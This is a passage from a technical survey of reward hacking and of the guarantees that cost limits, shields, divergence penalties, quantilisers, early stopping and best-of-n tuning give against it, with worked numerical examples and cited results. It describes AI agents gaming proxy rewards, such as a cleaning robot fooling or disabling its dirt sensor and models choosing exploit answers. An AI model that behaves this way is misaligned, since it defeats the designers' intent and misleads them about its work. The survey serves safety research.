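If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the count minus K. With K = 1, a robot that makes all four pieces disappear has delivered at least three. This holds in every run, not just on average.

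Osei trained the robot with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of the hard limit, and deliveries rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. The final policy still had a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so it must have ended the run holding a piece of dirt, although Osei describes it as free of abandonment. The robot also had help from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards those of the first program. All the training used one fixed layout.

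The guarantee is exact because Osei knew both ways of fooling the sensor and wrote a cost that covers them. Over a whole run, this cost equals the proxy minus the true reward. It is the earlier correction g with its sign changed, so anyone who can write this cost can also write the true reward. If the robot could also disable the sensor, the count might rise by 4 with no deliveries and no cost, and the guarantee would fail. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) puts it, guarantees "depend on the quantity actually controlled".

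### Action filters

A designer can also check each action just before it takes effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while leaving the learning algorithm mostly unchanged.

Blocking an action can do more than penalizing it. In the two-state example, blocking action 0 in state 1 leaves only "always stay", "always action 1" and the policies between them. Their visit counts lie on one line, so any proxy that ranks the two named policies correctly ranks all the remaining policies correctly. However, the block also removes constant switching, which is the best policy under the true reward in the penalty table, so the highest possible true return falls from 4 to 3. In larger problems, the remaining policies rarely lie on one line, and when they don't, Theorem 1 applies to the smaller environment left after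 blocking.

Filters can give strong guarantees against physical dangers. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a classical shield ensures that a program starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one. Designers often want to tolerate a little risk, because eliminating it may leave the program with nothing useful to do. But common filters that evaluate each action's risk separately don't guarantee any safety. If a filter allows actions with a 1 percent chance of disaster, a program that takes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what the program did earlier, and a filter that uses only the current state can't account for that.

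Most filters also rely on known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range of possible probabilities instead. Its filter admits exactly the policies that meet a formal safety requirement with a chosen probability in the worst case. When the range comes from sampled data, the guarantee holds with high confidence.

All of these results start from a definition of a bad state or a safety requirement. That definition usually doesn't cover an exploit that nobody has thought of, so the filter lets it through. Filters are much better suited to dangers that a designer can describe in advance than to unknown faults in a reward.

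### Learning from safe examples

If nobody can write the constraints down, a designer may be able to infer them from demonstrations by experts who respect them. However, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that different sets of constraints can fit the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who never enters a room may have been forbidden to, or may have had no reason to go there.

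*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) assumes that every constraint limits a weighted sum of measured features, such as average speed or time spent near people. If two policies respect such a limit, so does any policy whose average features lie between theirs. The method therefore allows only policies whose average features fall within the region spanned by the safe demonstrations. Without further assumptions, no larger region is certain to be safe.

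The same arithmetic applies to the true reward if the features are the visit counts. Suppose a designer has tested three policies and found true returns of 4, 6 and 7. Any policy whose visit counts are a weighted average of theirs has a true return of at least 4, even if training chose it using a badly faulty proxy. The proxy may still be hackable among these policies, but switching from one to another can't lower the true return by more than 3.

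A short list of tested policies gives the same lower bound on true return more simply. It also makes the proxy largely unnecessary, since a designer who has measured the true return of every policy on the list can pick the best one directly. Proxies are more useful for producing candidates for the list. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards this way, training a policy in a safe and controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

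Restricting policies this way sets a maximum true return as well as a minimum. A policy between the three tested ones can't have a true return above 7, the highest of the three, because its return is a weighted average of theirs. To get a better policy than any it has tested, a team has to let training go beyond the region where the guarantee holds.

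## What does a penalty for leaving a trusted policy guarantee?

Instead of forbidding policies outside a trusted region, a designer can let training leave the region and charge it for the distance. The program then maximises

proxy return − β × distance from the reference policy

The weight β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Researchers call such a penalty regularisation. Developers commonly train chatbots with this penalty, using an earlier version of the same model as the reference. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they add it because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

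### KL and chi-squared divergence

Let P(x) be the probability of some behaviour x under the trained policy, and Q(x) its probability under the reference policy. The behaviour can be a whole answer, or an action in a particular state if the visit counts are scaled to add up to 1. Two common measures of distance are:

KL divergence = the sum, over all x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Chi-squared divergence = the sum, over all x, of (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

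Both are zero when the policies behave identically and infinite when the trained policy does something the reference policy never does. The unit of KL divergence is the nat when using natural logarithms.

If the program gives a single answer, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(proxy reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this formula in its analysis.

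In the earlier four-answer example, the true reward is 0 for a bad answer, 1 for a fair one, 2 for a good one and 0 for the exploit, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 5 in the same order. The reference policy gives the exploit once in a thousand answers and has a true return of about 1.

| Weight β | Good answers | Exploits | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| 1 | 83% | 2% | 1.77 |
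| 0.7 | 89% | 5% | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% | 1.70 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 0.60 |

Lowering the penalty's weight first replaces bad and fair answers with good ones, then replaces good answers with exploits. The proxy return rises with each row of the table, so a designer who can measure only the proxy can't tell where to stop.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proved in *Correlated Proxies* that a chi-squared penalty can limit the damage if the proxy correlates with the true reward. For their bound, they standardise each reward by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there, which gives both rewards an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under that policy. Let r be their correlation, and let a policy's gain be its average standardised reward.

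1. Take the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which is the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. Under the reference policy, its average is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most √(variance × chi-squared).
3. Under the trained policy, the average of the unexplained part is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. This difference is therefore at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared).
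4. Rearranging gives the bound:

True gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy.

The most the bound can guarantee is lower for poorer proxies, even though it divides by r. Applying the second step to the proxy itself shows that the proxy gain can't exceed the square root of chi-squared. At a divergence of 1, the bound can therefore guarantee at most 0.5 when r is 0.8, and at most 0.27 when r is 0.5.

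The bound also suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ times the square root of chi-squared, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²). In the four-answer example, r is about 0.97 and λ is about 0.29. The policy that maximises this objective gives good answers 98.7 percent of the time and exploits 1.3 percent of the time. Its true return is 1.97, which is higher than the KL penalty achieves at any weight. The bound guarantees an improvement of 0.85 over the reference policy, and the actual improvement is 0.97.

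The bound is not always this useful. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but no policy has a lower bound above zero. In these environments, training to maximise the bound can do no better than stay at the reference policy, so it still prevents reward hacking but brings no improvement.

### Actions and visit counts

The bound depends on the distance between the two policies' visit counts, whereas the usual penalty for chatbots compares their action probabilities. In a long task, a small change in actions can greatly change which states the policy reaches. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and the trained policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence between their actions in that state is only about 0.004 nats. If neither policy can return, the reference policy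 is still in the safe state after 50 steps 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the trained policy.

In the insulin simulator, too, a policy stayed close to the reference policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin, but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for every penalty on action probabilities in a broad family, which includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment in which some policy has a better penalised score than the reference policy but a lower true return.

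The two ways of measuring distance give the same result for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt. For KL, they also give the same result if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Visit counts are harder to compare because nobody can calculate them exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and use its output to estimate how much more often the trained policy takes each action in each state than the trusted policy does. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

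### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the five environments where training on the proxy alone had led to reward hacking. Each figure is the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for that penalty. For visit counts, the table shows the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one on states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visit counts | Chi-squared, visit counts |
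|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |
| Gardening | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Measuring distance on visit counts rather than actions made the larger difference. In the insulin and pandemic environments, penalties on actions brought almost no improvement over the reference policy. With a chi-squared penalty on visit counts, the insulin policy achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. The pandemic policy achieved only 16 percent with chi-squared and 21 percent with KL.

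In the chatbot environment, a separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's. The median win rate was 52.8 percent with chi-squared and 51.5 percent with KL. The five chi-squared runs all fell between 52 and 54 percent, but one KL run ended in reward hacking and won 11.9 percent of its comparisons.

These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight using the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. In the traffic environment, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions was 0.00004. At a quarter of that weight, the median true reward fell from −1.15 thousand to −54.35 thousand, almost as low as without a penalty.

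### Why a KL penalty can fail

KL divergence can stay small even when a very rare event becomes much more likely. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1 percent produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. For this event, KL multiplies the new probability of 1 percent by the logarithm of the 10,000-fold increase, about 9.2, while chi-squared multiplies it by the increase itself. If the event is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 with only 0.08 nats of KL divergence.

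Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can be arbitrarily small in some cases. The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

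Suppose a policy raises the chance of a reward above t to 10/t, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. The original chance might be 1/t³ under a heavy-tailed reference policy, or e^(−t) under a light-tailed one.

| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
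| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme exploits bring at least the same gain while the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The theorem covers text generation, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

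The average of a light-tailed true reward, by contrast, can hardly rise when the KL divergence is close to zero. Errors in the proxy can therefore produce policies with an enormous proxy return and a true return no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result is much more encouraging when the true reward and the proxy's error are both light-tailed. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the two, they are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the true return of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the weight β falls towards zero. This is because e^(proxy reward/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and independence means the error factor doesn't make answers with a low true reward more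 likely relative to answers with a high one.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the four-answer example. The largest error there belongs to an answer with the lowest true reward. Reward hacking therefore occurred under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, even though the rewards have an upper limit and so the tail is light.

A proxy can fail even if its errors average out. Kwa and colleagues consider a true reward that follows a bell curve and a proxy that is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has large random errors that average zero. Nearly all of the highest proxy scores come from answers with errors, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues say the true reward approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because answers with true rewards near 1 need a smaller error to reach a given score.

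### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A model with a maximum answer length can give only finitely many answers, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can still behave that way over the range that matters in training. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random token sequences, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

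Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1 percent of answers would move the policy about 13 nats away from the trusted one and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they artificially altered the rewards in one experiment and attacked a reward model with unusual token sequences in another. In both, penalties based on Rényi divergence limited extreme rewards better than KL penalties did, and kept the proxy in closer agreement with a reference reward. One version of Rényi divergence is ln(1 + chi-squared), so limiting it also limits chi-squared.

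Zhang, Li and colleagues also proved that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy return from growing without bound for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards. This removes the mechanism behind catastrophic Goodhart, but a bounded proxy return doesn't imply a higher true return.

The evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of reward hacking in chatbots. Kwa and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which optimising small reward models eventually lowered the true reward, and think this probably happened because errors and true reward are not independent. Their theorem proves only that bad policies exist near the reference policy, not that training finds them. They consider a bad outcome likely, though, if developers hold the KL divergence fixed while the proxy return keeps growing. Capping the proxy reward would prevent this, but a cap can introduce its own error.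 For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is lower than it needs to be. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standardised units, the lowest possible true gain is

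r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − proxy gain²)

The first term is the part of the true gain that follows from the correlation. The second is the loss if everything else the policy changed turns out as badly as possible. The first term already counts changes that raise the proxy, so the formula subtracts them from chi-squared.

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement is now 0.8 instead of 0.5. At a divergence of 4, it barely changes, from −0.25 to −0.24. For the best chi-squared policy in the four-answer example, it rises from 0.85 to 0.97, almost exactly the actual improvement.

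Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst cases below are in standardised units, where the reference policy scores 0:

| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: new method | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
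| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Gardening | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

In all five environments, the new method had a better worst case than ORPO and achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy. ORPO achieved a lower true reward than the reference policy in the pandemic environment, but a higher one than the new method in three others. Every worst case was negative, so neither method was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy in any environment. The worst-case calculation also leaves out behaviour that never appeared under the reference policy, and there is no limit on the loss from such behaviour.

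A designer who knows more about the true reward can get a stronger guarantee. In a second version, Liu, Sun and Zheng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they instead used the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

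The method also needs a value for the correlation r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, rather than measuring the correlation. In the gardening environment, assumed correlations from 0.2 to 0.6 led to true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24, all above the reference policy's 5.96. At 0.1 and at 0.7 or more, the true reward was about 1 or less. A low r should keep the policy near the reference, so the failure at 0.1 probably came from the training or the estimated distances, not from the bound.

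### What the designer needs in advance

All these guarantees are relative to the reference policy, so they are worth little if that policy is poor. A penalty also doesn't remove exploits the reference policy already uses. In SocioHack, the untrained model already found many of the loopholes, which may be why penalizing drift from it made little difference.

The designer also needs to know the correlation, or at least a lower bound on it. For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound from its accuracy. If its mean squared error under the reference policy is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. But measuring the correlation or the error requires true rewards for a sample of behaviour, and the sample can miss the cases that matter.

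Suppose the exploit in the four-answer example had a proxy reward of 500 and occurred once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the designer would then measure a correlation of about 0.98 between the proxy and the true reward. The actual correlation would be 0.23, because the exploit accounts for most of the proxy's variance. With the measured values, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would guarantee that always giving the exploit improves the true return by almost 390 standard deviations. With the correct values, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.7, and the actual loss is 1.2.

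Even with a good reference policy and a known correlation, the penalty limits how much training can achieve. The true gain, like the proxy gain, can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty for rare behaviour is the same whether that behaviour is an exploit or an excellent answer. If the reference policy gives the best answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives it has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

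Developers can go further by making the trained policy the new reference and training again. Under a KL penalty, ten rounds at weight β in theory lead to the same policy as one round at β/10, since each round multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential factor. The proxy reward followed this prediction in experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but resetting the reference led to a significantly higher true reward than lowering the weight. The chi-squared bound can cover each round separately only if the designer remeasures the correlation under each new reference policy.

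## What does limiting the amount of optimisation guarantee?

A designer can also keep the faulty proxy but optimise it less. The program might choose at random among good options, stop training early, or take the best of only a few candidates. Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited degree of optimisation can be useful, but they did not show how to find that degree.

### Quantilisers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for systems whose goal leaves out something people care about, such as a trading system with no reason to avoid causing a market crash. Her quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' original proportions. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and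 as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

The quantiliser's guarantee covers costs that the proxy leaves out. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, P(a) the quantiliser's probability of taking it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative.

1. The quantiliser drops every action outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so P(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
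2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives: expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the trusted distribution / q.

If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit if all the costly actions are in the top 1 percent. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know the cost function.

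In the earlier four-answer example, the exploit has the highest proxy reward but occurs only once in a thousand answers under the reference policy:

| Fraction q | Good answers | Exploits | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 0.2% | 1.66 |
| 0.334 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 1.80 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

Many values of q work well here because good answers are common and the exploit is rare. If the best answers were as rare as the exploit, no value of q would make them more likely than the exploit.

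### When the cost bound is not enough

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, the correction g from earlier. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations, then a quantiliser that uses those demonstrations as its trusted distribution has a true return of at least its proxy return minus k/q. Taylor proved that under these assumptions no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with a suitable q.

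The result changes if the proxy can also underrate actions. Suppose one demonstrated action in a thousand does hidden harm of 1,000, and another one in a thousand brings a hidden benefit of 1,000. The two cancel, so the demonstrations look faultless on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful action in the top 1 percent and the beneficial one lower, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks the harmful action 10 percent of the time and loses 100 on average. The bound on harm still holds, because the demonstrations' harm alone averages 1, and 1/0.01 is 100. But the designer can no longer infer that harm from how well the demonstrations went overall. Carey proved that if hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

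The factor 1/q also applies to a single choice, so it multiplies across successive choices. If a program picks each of ten successive actions from the top tenth, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Carey avoids this by ranking whole recorded runs, then training a network to imitate the best.

Carey tried this on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. However, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A lack of data may have contributed to the weaker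 results, since the top 1 percent of 380 pinball recordings is about four.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these guarantees assume something about where the proxy is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that some such assumption is necessary. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the program observes a reward that may be corrupted in any way. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable true return. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, even if the policy learns from everything it has observed.

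The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. Take the world with the largest gap between the best true return over t steps, M, and the worst, m.
2. In the mirror world, replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.
3. The program can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If its true return is G in the first, it is t − G in the second, where the best possible return is t − m.
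4. Its regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m, the largest regret any policy can have.

Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From the observed rewards alone, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

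### Random choice when few states are corrupt

The outlook improves if only a small fraction f of the states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising program that visits every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They assume that it can reach and remain in any state, and that high rewards are common: for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. At most f/(1 − δ) of the states it chooses from are then corrupt, so its average true reward per step is at least

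δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt (f = 0.001), this bound is 0.94, so the regret per step is at most 0.06. Under the same assumptions, a program that maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because it can settle in a single corrupt state where the observed reward is high.

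Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009, and the quantilising program with a threshold of 0.2 averaged 0.74. Picking at random among the five high-reward tiles should give 0.72. With one goal tile, the program averaged 0.38 at the same threshold, and 0.13 and 0.05 at higher ones. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles and should give the same average, so the implementation probably departed from the simple definition.

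The random choice has to be between different sources of reward. A version of the standard algorithm that chose its actions partly at random averaged only 0.11 with four goals. In larger problems, thousands of policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, and sampling among them gives no protection. In the boat race, for instance, a program could circle the lagoon in many slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantiliser that samples among policies supported by separate sets of states, but they say it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

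### Early stopping

Training usually improves a policy step by step, so another option is to stop partway. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Each reward is an arrow in the space of visit counts, pointing in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's arrow raises both returns. But the policy eventually reaches the boundary of the solid of visit counts and has to turn along it. Each turn takes the path farther from the proxy's arrow and may point it in a direction that lowers the true return.

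Suppose the designer knows that the two arrows are at most θ apart. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, the true return can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which means that cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ, because it is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the steepest possible gain. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

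proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain per unit of distance

The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality. If θ is a correct upper limit, no step taken before stopping can lower the true return. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, the rule stops at the policy with the best worst-case true return on the path.

In the earlier three-answer example, the angle is 10.9 degrees, so the rule lets training continue while the gain is at least 19 percent of the steepest gain. Starting from equal probabilities, training along the steepest path first reduces the probability of bad answers to zero, then replaces fair answers with good ones at 65 percent of the steepest gain. Because this is above 19 percent, the rule never stops training, and the program ends up always giving good answers even though the proxy is hackable.

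In the four-answer example, however, the guarantee holds but allows little improvement. The angle is 87.7 degrees, so the rule allows only steps with at least 99.9 percent of the steepest gain. Starting from the reference policy, optimisation follows a straight path until the program gives no more bad answers, and then the rule stops it. The program then gives 44 percent good answers and 41 percent exploits, and its true return has risen only from 1.00 to 1.04. A quantiliser reaches a true return of 1.99 because it uses how rare the exploit is under the reference policy, whereas the angle treats all four answers alike.

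Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true return ended below an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented this every time, but stopping early lost 10 to 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. They gave the rule the correct angle, but a designer would have to estimate it from the accuracy of the reward learning or from expert judgements. Overestimating the angle only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can remove the protection entirely.

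### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also optimise a proxy without any training. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the quantiliser's cost bound applies with n in place of 1/q. If the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.001, the expected cost when n is 100 is at most 0.1.

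In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true reward and trained proxies on its judgements. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxies were optimised further, and the fall was smaller for larger proxies and for those trained on more data.

Not every proxy follows this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two proxies for a program with five possible answers:

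| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The chance that all n answers are at or below a given score is that chance for one answer, raised to the power n, so the returns follow exactly:

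| n | Proxy A: proxy return | Proxy A: true return | Proxy B: true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, the true return rises from 0.3085 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as the program chooses answer e more often. Optimising with a KL penalty gives a similar curve that peaks at about 0.67. With proxy B, the true return falls from the start under both methods, so the best choice is not to optimise. Limiting how far the policy can move doesn't help with proxy B either. Restricting the program to a family of policies that can't concentrate on e gives a final true return of 0.60 with proxy A but only 0.04 with proxy B.

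Under the reference policy, the correlation with the true reward is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B, so a designer can detect a proxy like B with a modest sample of ordinary answers. When the KL penalty is very strong, loosening it slightly changes the true return in proportion to the covariance of the proxy and true rewards. A positive correlation therefore means that a little optimisation helps, but it doesn't show when to stop.

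### A single turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the true return has at most one turning point, which would make the best stopping point easy to find. The paper replaces each answer's proxy score with its percentile u, the share of reference answers that score lower. The percentile of the best-of-n winner then has density n × u^(n−1).

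The theorem covers families of policies controlled by one number, such as n in best-of-n. Raising that number must shift probability towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of new to old probability always increases with u. The rate at which the log density changes with that number must also increase with u. Best-of-n satisfies both conditions. The true reward must be bounded, but it can vary with u in any way.

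This claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward at percentile u is u − u^10 + u^100, which satisfies every assumption. The true return of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). It rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25, and rises again to 0.58 at n = 100. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward rises with the percentile to a single peak and then falls. Both proxies in the five-answer example fit this pattern. For proxy B, the formula gives a turning point below n = 1, which a designer cannot choose.

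Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in a method called HedgeTune. The designer collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the estimated true return stops rising:

the integral from 0 to 1 of true reward(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

If the true return changes direction more than once, a solution may be a low point or the lower of two peaks. A designer can avoid this by estimating the true return at every n from the same sample and comparing all the estimates.

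They tested the method with a large reward model as the true reward and small ones as proxies, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When selecting by the proxy eventually lowered the true reward, the method found a setting near the true reward's peak. When selecting by the proxy always lowered the true reward, the best setting was the reference policy.

They also tuned a softer kind of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 percent of answers, tuned soft selection had a true reward about 10 percent higher than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

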